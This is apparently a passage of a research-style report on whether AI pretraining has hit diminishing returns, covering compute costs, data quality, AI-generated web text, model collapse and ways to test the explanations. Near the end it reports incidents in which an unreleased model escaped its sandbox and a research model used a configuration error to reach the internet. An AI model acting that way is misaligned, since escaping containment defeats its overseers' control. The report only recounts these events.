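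There is little reason to think this explains the designs of GPT-4 or GPT-5. Neither a router nor a mixture of experts averages the predictions of separately trained models. The experiment's conditions were also far from those at the frontier laboratories. Each small model had 1.5 parameters for every token, and the best single model of that size read its text 16 times. A laboratory that copied these proportions with 10 trillion tokens would have to train several dense models with 15 trillion parameters each. Each model would take about 1.4 × 10^28 operations, nearly 30 times the compute of the largest runs that Mohri and colleagues cite. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar advantage throughout, but it is unknown whether the advantage would hold at 10 trillion.

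### How much has better text contributed?

A laboratory can also improve its models by choosing their training text more carefully. Patel and Han tried to measure how much this had contributed to pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked to by Reddit users to large web collections filtered by trained classifiers. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions instead of by their losses.

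At 10^19 operations, training on the text of 2025 was 12.0 times as efficient as training on the text of 2019, while better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they would make training about 44 times as efficient. This suggests that developers found much better ways to use web text in the same years that people worried they were running out of it.

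Patel and Han warn that the ratio may not apply to large models. Their runs used about a fifty-millionth of the compute of the largest ones. A small model has limited capacity and benefits greatly from careful selection, but a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection, as Mohri and colleagues found. The comparison also understates the value of better recipes, because many of them made very large runs possible, and no experiment at this scale can show that benefit. The result could also depend on the choice of test. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering with a quality classifier improved scores on question sets but did not lower the loss on high-quality text.

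If better text has been the main source of progress, a shortage could still slow pretraining, because developers can select from the same web only so many times. Patel and Han think the outcome depends on whether synthetic data can enlarge a collection without making the models worse. The laboratories clearly use a lot of synthetic data. Patel and Han did not test it, but they say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail. The experiments by Kang and colleagues are encouraging, but they only cover models of up to 3 billion parameters.

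## Has AI-generated text spoiled the training data?

AI-generated text has probably not done much harm to pretraining so far, but no published test is large enough to confirm this. By mid-2026, AI systems had written or edited between a tenth and a third of English-language web pages, depending on the estimate. In experiments, models get steadily worse if each generation trains only on the output of the one before. AI laboratories face less risk than this because they still have human-written text from earlier years and can choose what to add to it.

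### How much of the web did AI write?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement of AI-generated text on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls that Common Crawl, the public web archive, made between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. In the last crawl, an estimated 24 per cent of these pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The yearly growth rates they report imply a share of about 2 per cent in February 2023 and 11 per cent in January 2025. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so AI-generated web text can't be the reason for that model's design.

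A simple random sample would have contained few pages from the web's most linked-to sites, so the researchers sampled heavily from those sites, then weighted the results to match the whole archive. AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, and on 11.6 per cent of pages from the best connected, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The share was 29.5 per cent on .com addresses but about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov.

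These figures include a correction for the detectors' mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags a share *a* of human pages, catches a share *s* of AI pages and flags a share *F* of all pages, the true share of AI pages is

(F − a) / (s − a)

The team's main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, when people wrote nearly everything. It caught 72 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts in a standard benchmark. If it flags 20 per cent of a set of pages, the formula estimates that about 23 per cent are AI-generated. The team's full model also lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

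### A tenth or a third?

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and detector but got a much lower figure. In a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, the detector found significant signs of AI writing on 10 per cent. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8 per cent for pages entirely in English.

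The lower figure has no correction for detector errors. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for the essay, the detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. Using that rate and the benchmark's 72 per cent in the formula raises the estimate only to about 13 per cent.

Two other differences, in page length and detector setting, may matter more. Pew mentions no minimum length, whereas only 58 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl met the 500-character rule. If none of the shorter pages contained AI text, a third of the longer pages would be about a fifth of all pages. Pew also seems to have used a stricter setting, since the same detector flagged far fewer of its early pages. A stricter setting misses more AI text, so the true share could be well above 13 per cent. However, Pew checked seven crawls with a commercial detector that flagged almost nothing from before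 ChatGPT, and the two detectors' totals were reasonably close.

The range of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent that Visokay and colleagues give for their overall estimate looks too narrow. On the real web, their second detector flagged AI pages hardly more often than human ones, so their estimate depends mainly on the first, Open Pangram. They had to use benchmarks to estimate how much AI text it catches, because nobody has a labelled sample of AI-written web pages.

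### New pages and the whole stock

Much higher figures circulate in the press, usually because they describe only new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took the oldest saved copy of each page they sampled from the Internet Archive and treated the date of that copy as the page's publication date. They kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran a commercial detector on each page's longest paragraph. The share of new pages that the detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted had reached roughly 35 per cent by mid-2025.

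Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) reports an even higher share. Graphite, a marketing agency, ran three AI detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged their results. The share of articles that were mainly AI-generated reached 36 per cent a year after ChatGPT's launch and has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025. The detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of older articles and, on average, missed fewer than 2 per cent of the articles that Graphite generated as a test. Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had edited. It suspects that the share stopped growing because publishers found that AI-generated articles do badly in search results.

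| Measurement | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 crawl | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, same crawl | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Same crawl, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

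The two figures from Bestvater and colleagues are consistent if newer pages are a minority of the crawl. If 35 per cent of pages published since ChatGPT's release carry signs of AI, and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of older pages, the total reaches 10 per cent when newer pages make up about a quarter of the crawl. This is a rough calculation, because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages state a date and those pages may not be typical.

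The sources that developers value most may contain less AI text. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) estimated in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* that 4.36 per cent of the English articles created in August 2024 had significant AI-generated content. Those articles are a tiny part of the encyclopaedia, so its overall share was much lower.

### What gets through the filters

None of these studies measured what a laboratory trains on. Developers discard most of a crawl, and their filters can lower or raise the share of AI text. Suppose 24 per cent of pages contain AI text and a filter keeps 1 per cent of the human pages. If it keeps 0.5 per cent of the AI pages, they make up 14 per cent of the training set. If it keeps 2 per cent of them, perhaps because it favours fluent and orderly prose, they make up 39 per cent.

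Whether these pages do harm also depends on what they contain. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were about 33 per cent more similar to each other in meaning than human pages were, and much more cheerful in tone. But the fact-checkers the team hired did not find significantly more false statements in months with more AI text, and writing style was not significantly more uniform in those months. A model trained on such pages might therefore produce less varied text before it became less accurate.

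### How model collapse works

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that occurs when each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones. A simple example uses numbers instead of text. We draw *n* numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), fit a new normal distribution to them, draw *n* numbers from that one, and repeat.

The standard fit, called maximum likelihood, sets the new curve's centre to the sample's average and its variance to the average squared distance from that centre. The sample's average is the centre that makes this distance smallest, so using it instead of the true centre makes the fitted variance slightly too small on average. With *n* numbers per generation, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n) times the old variance after one generation and (1 − 1/n)^t times the original after *t* generations. If *n* is 100, half the expected variance is gone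 after 69 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, but the curve still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1. If that factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, one generation of each would leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. In a few chains of generations the curve grows very wide, which keeps the average variance from falling, while in nearly all the others it shrinks towards a single point.

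In text, rare material disappears first. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often a fact appears, which is in one of every 10,000 documents, and it writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, the successor has no example to learn from, so the fact is unlikely to return. Larger samples delay this loss, but they can still miss rarer facts.

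### The language-model experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the idea famous in a 2024 Nature paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They point out that real models have errors beyond those from sampling, because a network can't represent every distribution and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

For their language test, they further trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The generated text, which was as long as the original, became the training set for the next generation of the model.

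In one version, later generations were trained without any of the original articles. They became clearly worse at predicting real Wikipedia text and produced strange sentences that the first model would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In the other version, the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original articles in every generation's training data, and the models got only slightly worse.

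The headline result thus comes from removing all the human text, which no laboratory has a reason to do. The researchers may also have made the result worse by generating text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so produced less varied text than sampling from the models' own probabilities would have. And the experiment covered only further training of a small model, not pretraining.

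### Keeping the human text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if synthetic text is added to the human text instead of replacing it. In the earlier bell curve example, each generation would add *n* new numbers to the pool, and the next curve would be fitted to everything collected so far, including the original sample.

| Numbers drawn per generation | Expected variance after 10 generations, replacing | After 100 generations, replacing | After any number of generations, adding |
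|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% | at least 84% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | at least 98% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | at least 99.8% |

Adding works because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the numbers, and its expected effect on the variance is a hundredth of the first batch's. The total loss is therefore proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, a sum that never exceeds 1.65.

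Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If synthetic data replace the old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.65 times that of the first generation, even though the original data's share of the total shrinks toward zero.

They then trained small language models, with 9 to 126 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with each model's output raised the loss from one generation to the next, while adding the output to the stories kept it level or lowered it slightly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data prevents further decline, but it doesn't show how models trained on human text would fare.

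A more serious objection is that the training set keeps growing, so each generation needs more compute than the last. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the pool of data grows but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. The models got worse slowly, without the runaway errors that came from replacing all the data.

### Why a small share might still matter

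In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) conclude, more pessimistically, that even if only 1 per cent of the training data is synthetic, a model can stop improving at a certain point, however much data it gets. They assume that the synthetic examples are wrong in a consistent way and that the training procedure can't tell them apart from real ones.

Suppose the true relationship between two quantities is a line with a slope of 1, but the synthetic examples follow a slope of 0.8. If synthetic examples make up a tenth of the data, the fitted slope approaches 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 as the dataset grows. Adding more data in the same proportions therefore doesn't correct the error.

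This doesn't contradict the result for accumulated data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each generation's mistakes are random, so larger samples average them out, while Dohmatob and colleagues assume a shared bias, which averaging can't remove. Such a bias is plausible because language models share some habits, such as a cheerful tone.

The error may also be very small. In the example, the slope is off by 0.02, compared with 0.2 for purely synthetic data. The squared error, which such a fit minimises, is therefore a hundred times smaller. With a synthetic share of 1 per cent, it would be ten thousand times smaller than with purely synthetic data. "Collapse" here means an error that never quite disappears, but that a laboratory might never notice.

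A large enough bias would look like diminishing returns because it would raise the floor of the scaling law. In the worked example with the original Chinchilla constants, the last tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.043. If the older model was trained on clean text and the newer model's text raised the floor by 0.02, the laboratory would see only about half that improvement. The next tenfold increase would bring its full gain again, provided the text did not get any worse.

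Dohmatob and colleagues also find that synthetic data can harm a larger model more, because the larger model fits the false pattern more closely. Beyond a certain size, which can be extremely large for very big datasets, making the model larger may reduce the harm but doesn't eliminate it. They found supporting evidence in small language models, but their theory concerns a much simpler kind of network.

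### Which assumptions fit a laboratory?

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) lists eight definitions of model collapse used in research, some of which conflict. Some researchers mean that the error grows without limit, others that rare material disappears, and others that the scaling law changes. A model whose error levels off slightly higher than it otherwise would has collapsed by the last definition but not by the first. The paper concludes that several of the most alarming scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so he is not neutral in this dispute, but his point about the definitions holds regardless.

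Laboratories' situation resembles the accumulation experiments more than the Nature experiment. Common Crawl has archived web pages since 2008, and text published later can't contaminate a page it saved in 2015. A laboratory can train on those older pages again and choose how much recent text to add. Because its compute is limited, its situation is probably closest to the one Kazdan and colleagues studied, in which each model trains on a limited sample from a growing pool. A filter that can recognise bad text makes that sample better than a random one.

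The web also differs from all these experiments in how the text is produced. People decide what to ask for, often correct the answer and publish only some of it. The pages also come from many models, and Dolezal and colleagues note that it is still an open question whether collapse occurs in such a mixture or only when models learn from others in their own lineage.

Old archives don't cover recent events, though. To learn about a war or a programming tool from 2026, a model needs text written since then, and AI systems may have written much of it. If AI-generated text does serious damage, it will probably show first in models' answers about the last few years.

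### Tests on real crawls

The most direct test so far comes from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. In 2024, while building its FineWeb collection, a team trained two small models on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which date from 2013 to early 2024. Each model had just under 2 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens. Models trained on the latest snapshots were among the best on the team's tests, whereas they should have done worse if AI text were ruining the web as training material.

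The team wondered whether AI text might even have helped. To roughly estimate how much there was, they counted phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". The count was nearly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. Because the snapshots also differ in which sites the crawler visited and in other ways the team could not fully explain, they concluded only that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm.

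The test also came too early to capture most of the rise. Visokay and colleagues estimate that only about 7 per cent of .com pages contained AI text in early 2024, compared with 29.5 per cent in August 2026. Patel and Han found that newer text collections train better models, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the collections' makers also improved their filters.

Experiments with known shares of synthetic text are informative, but that text usually differs from the AI text found on the web. Kang and colleagues used deliberately produced synthetic text and called their results mixed evidence on model collapse. Training on rewritten web pages caused no decline at the scales they considered, while training on textbooks that a model had written from scratch caused some of the predicted damage. Most AI text on the web is probably closer to the textbooks, since a model often writes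 it from a short prompt. It could be worse for training than the textbooks, because nobody chose it for teaching.

No laboratory appears to have published a large-scale test that trains the same model on datasets differing only in their share of the AI text that actually circulates on the web. The best evidence at the frontier is therefore indirect. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, while the share of AI text on the web was growing by about 8 percentage points a year, faster than ever before. AI text therefore did not stop pretraining from improving, but it could still have done some harm, since OpenAI measures that loss on code and may have filtered out much of the AI text.

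## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

The most useful evidence would come from experiments that change one thing at a time, such as the amount of text, its age or the size of the model. Laboratories have published few of these at full scale. Outsiders mostly see product designs, release dates and prices, which fit several explanations about equally well.

### What each explanation predicts

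"Falling returns" is too vague to test, because gains shrink even when a scaling law holds perfectly. The table therefore uses a stronger claim, "broken scaling", which means that large models do worse than expected even with plenty of good text. The expectation comes from a curve that a laboratory has fitted to its own smaller models, trained with the same methods on fresh, clean text. Predictions in italics appear in more than one row, so they can't be used to tell those rows apart.

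| Explanation | Largest training run | Loss against compute | Repetition and spending on data | Models trained on later crawls | Where modularity appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | *Stops growing* until money or chips arrive | *On the curve* | *Little change* | *No worse* | *In training*, to make runs cheaper |
| Broken scaling | *Stops growing* after a large run disappoints | *Above the curve*, even with fresh, clean text | *Little change*, since more text would not help | *No worse* | Everywhere, including the most expensive products |
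| Data exhaustion | *May keep growing* for a while | *Above the curve* until the laboratory adds fresh text | *Both rise* | *No worse* | *In training*, to learn more from the same text |
| Polluted data | *May keep growing* | *Above the curve*, but only with recent text | More spending on filters and older text | Worse | Nowhere in particular |
| Cheaper serving | *May keep growing*, since a large model can teach small ones | *On the curve* | *Both may rise*, since small models train on more text | *No worse* | In serving, mainly in cheap products |

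The size of the largest run is a weak clue. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology news site. GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 operations in 2025 if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern. Anthropic could afford larger runs by then, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the modest ones. But scarce chips, better methods or a preference for post-training could each explain them even if scaling still works. Kaplan's disclosure also covers only "most" of the models, so a few could be much larger.

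The last column is not much more informative. A laboratory would want the savings of a mixture of experts under any of the five explanations. Extra computation on hard questions, such as the parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro, is useful even while pretraining improves, so modularity in the most expensive products is weak evidence that scaling has broken down.

### Why a router barely changes the odds

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an observation should change our beliefs. We multiply the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of the observation if that explanation is true, then divide each result by the sum of all the results.

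The example below uses numbers invented for illustration and treats exactly one explanation as true, although in reality several could be. A "high loss" means that a large model trained on plenty of fresh, clean text has a clearly higher loss than predicted by any curve that fits the smaller models' results.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a router | Probability after seeing a router | Chance of a high loss | Probability after seeing a high loss instead |
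|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 20% | 90% | 20.2% | 5% | 5% |
| Broken scaling | 20% | 90% | 20.2% | 80% | 80% |
| Data exhaustion | 20% | 85% | 19.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Polluted data | 20% | 85% | 19.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Cheaper serving | 20% | 95% | 21.3% | 5% | 5% |

Seeing a router raises the probability of broken scaling only from 20 to 20.2 per cent, because a laboratory would probably use one whichever explanation was true. Seeing a high loss raises it from 20 to 80 per cent, because that result would be rare under the other explanations.

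A sceptic could reply that routers are much less common when scaling works. If the chance of seeing a router were 90 per cent under broken scaling and 45 per cent otherwise, seeing one would raise the probability of broken scaling to 33 per cent. But the sceptic would then have to explain why laboratories with improving models so often give up the savings. And if adopting a router is evidence for broken scaling, the sceptic should count OpenAI's later removal of its router as evidence against it.

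### Loss against compute

The most direct test of whether scaling has broken down is to plot the loss of successive frontier models against their training compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each do this with numbers they already have. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 models, as Cotra and Denain note, but only by date, and Raschka is still waiting for a plot against compute. Magic published losses by compute for its own much smaller models. Its largest run improved less than the earlier ones would suggest, though compute probably didn't increase by equal steps between runs.

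We can try a crude version with two of OpenAI's models. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and IT之家 reports 0.876 for GPT-4.5, a fall of 0.034. Karpathy's remark about version numbers implies that GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times the compute, which should remove about 30 per cent of the reducible loss under the original Chinchilla exponents. OpenAI has since reached a loss of about 0.76, so the floor must be lower than that, and GPT-4's reducible loss must have been at least 0.15. Ten times the compute should therefore have lowered the loss by at least 0.045. On these numbers, the actual fall was smaller than predicted by a quarter or more.

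However, this result could reverse if OpenAI did not correct its chart for the change of tokenizer. Suppose GPT-4.5 splits the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-4. GPT-4's comparable loss would then be 0.958, and GPT-4.5 would pass the test easily, with a fall of 0.082 against an expected minimum of 0.059. The result is also uncertain because the exponents come from ordinary text instead of code, and "ten times" is a rough figure.

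A test would avoid these problems if the laboratory made its forecast before the large run, kept its methods fixed, and measured the loss on both prose and code in bits per byte. Microsoft's Suleyman suggests this unit for comparing laboratories that use different tokenizers. The laboratory would not have to publish anything sensitive if an outside evaluator checked the results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for all the frontier companies.

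### One large model against several

To find out whether a modular system is better than a single model, a laboratory would have to give both the same total compute for training and serving combined. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and serving takes about two.

Suppose a single model uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens. The alternative is to also train a 20-billion-parameter model on the same text and have a router send the smaller model 80 per cent of the work.

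| Tokens served | Total operations, one model | Total operations, two models and a router |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 6.2 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| 100 trillion | 26 × 10^24 | 14 × 10^24 |

With few users, training the second model takes more compute than it saves. It begins to save compute overall at about 9 trillion tokens served, and at 100 trillion the modular system needs little more than half as much compute as the single model. In a fair test, the laboratory would then use the difference to enlarge the modular system, or to improve the single model, until both used the same total compute.

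A win for the modular system at high volume would be evidence only about serving costs. A win at low volume with plenty of fresh text would count against large models, because neither serving costs nor a data shortage could explain it.

A large laboratory could run this comparison at full scale, and a university could do it with small models. Nobody appears to have published one that counts both kinds of compute, but existing experiments cover parts of it. Ant Group trained a mixture-of-experts model that matched a dense model using about a seventh of the training compute. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams of agents did better than a single agent with a comparable token budget on some tasks and much worse on others.

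### The same training on old and new crawls

Comparing models trained on different crawls is an unusually clear test, because only the polluted-data explanation predicts that later crawls make worse training text. The test also takes little compute. Hugging Face trained 192 models of just under 2 billion parameters, using about 3 × 10^20 operations for each and about 2 per cent of the compute that DeepSeek used for V3 in total. A university with a moderate budget could repeat the experiment on a selection of crawls. Hugging Face found no drastic harm, but its newest crawl was from early 2024, before most of the rise in AI text.

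Researchers could build two training sets from one recent crawl, with equal numbers of tokens and the same mix of sites. One set would keep AI pages in their usual proportion, and the other would replace every page that a detector flags as AI-written with one written by a person. This would be better than repeating the test on crawls from 2026, because crawls differ in which sites they cover.

Detectors miss some AI text, which would make any harm look smaller. If 24 per cent of the pages contain AI text and the detector catches 72 per cent of those, replacing the flagged pages would still leave AI text in about 7 per cent of the cleaner set, so the experiment would lack a baseline of zero. The researchers should also train models of several sizes, since Dohmatob and colleagues found that synthetic data can harm larger models more.

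### More compute or more text

A data shortage and a limit on large models can produce the same disappointing results in a training run. A laboratory can tell them apart by holding the text fixed and adding compute, then holding compute fixed and adding text.

Kim and colleagues did the first of these with 200 million tokens, and their ensembles went below the limit that a single model approached as it grew.

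For the other half of the test, the laboratory trains two large models with equal compute, one on repeated text and one on fresh text. In the worked example with the original Chinchilla constants, a model trained with 10^27 operations reaches a loss of 1.815 if it has only 3.2 trillion tokens and 1.764 if it has as much text as it needs, so the expected difference is about 0.05. If fresh text lowers the loss by about that much, the laboratory was short of data. If fresh text barely changes the loss and it is still too high, a shortage of data was not the cause.

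A laboratory can try this without new text by training one model four times on a quarter of its collection and another once on all of it. Muennighoff and colleagues did this with much smaller models and found almost no difference in loss, but no frontier laboratory appears to have published the same comparison at its own scale. Patel and Han also held compute fixed, at 10^19 operations, but varied the quality of the text instead of its quantity. They found that better text helped more than better training recipes.

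### Better methods can hide the effect of size

A plot of loss against compute can mislead if the methods change between models. GPT-4.5 and Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 are an example. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the MAI-Base-2 run took 38 days on 16,000 chips. If each chip managed 10^15 operations per second, the run took about 5 × 10^25 operations. The middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 gives about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, if each of its older chips managed 4 × 10^14 per second. These speeds are assumptions, but GPT-4.5 would still have used more compute even if they were off by a large amount.

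| Model | Estimated training compute | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-2 (2026) | 5 × 10^25 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 2.7 × 10^26 | 0.876 |

Microsoft's model did better with a fifth of the compute because Microsoft trained it more than a year later, with better methods and probably better text. A line through these two points would therefore wrongly suggest that five times the compute makes a model worse. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. It adds that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

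Researchers can't simply subtract this progress, because some methods help more at larger scale. Suppose a new design needs half the compute of the old one at 10^20 operations, a quarter at 10^22 and an eighth at 10^24. A laboratory that scales up through these sizes over several years may mistake one discovery for three. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which argues that a handful of such methods account for most of the apparent progress in loss per unit of compute. If that is right, explanations that credit better methods understate how much larger runs have contributed.

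Fast progress in methods also gives laboratories a reason to keep runs short, as Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) points out. A longer run must start earlier, and so can't use what researchers discover in the meantime. Suppose a laboratory wants a model by a fixed date and can train for three months or six. The longer run uses twice the compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, starting three months earlier means using methods that are less efficient by a factor of about 1.3, so the longer run is effectively 1.5 times as large. If they become ten times as efficient, it is only about 1.1 times as large. The laboratory would choose the short run even though the scaling law still held.

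Laboratories may also improve their models without lowering the loss. According to a guess in the same post, methods for lowering loss had recently improved somewhat more slowly than before, partly because AI companies had shifted their focus to reinforcement learning and better data. Kaplan's figures, as IT之家 reports them, fit that guess. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Outsiders therefore can't infer the quality of a model's pretraining from its capabilities alone.

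### Shortages of chips

A laboratory may hold back a larger model because it lacks the hardware to serve it. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI is in this position. He expects that it won't be able to offer all its users a flagship model as large as 2026 pretraining compute calls for until Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems are widely available, mostly in 2029. By his estimate, Google and Anthropic could do so in 2026 and 2027 with Google's Ironwood chips. These are one forum commenter's forecasts, but they suggest comparing laboratories. A limit on large models would affect every laboratory at about the same model size, whereas a shortage of hardware or of electricity for data centres would affect laboratories unevenly.

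### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI also stopped some of its training in 2026 for safety reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Training restarted on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new defences, which took a lot of computing power.

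Someone who knew only that OpenAI had delayed its training could think the company had lost faith in larger models. But the pauses probably had little effect on the pretraining record. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models in October. At the 2026 rate of improvement, even a one-month stop in pretraining would have raised the pretraining loss on a given date by only about 0.013.

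Anthropic has also called for laboratories to slow frontier development, but it said in its share filing that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi. The call is therefore a poor explanation for the modest size of most Claude runs.

OpenAI's proposed limits on loss could distort the evidence much more than a short pause would. If laboratories agreed not to go below a loss of 0.70, their curves would flatten there whether or not scaling still worked. Larsen and colleagues expect that researchers would keep finding better methods without using them in frontier runs. If the laboratories later lifted the limit, the loss could drop very quickly, and the plot would again show a stall followed by a sudden acceleration.

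A limit would also give companies a reason to make their loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be highly capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might find it harder to judge an odd tokenizer or an unusual choice of training text. Loss figures from before any such agreement will therefore be easier to interpret than later ones.
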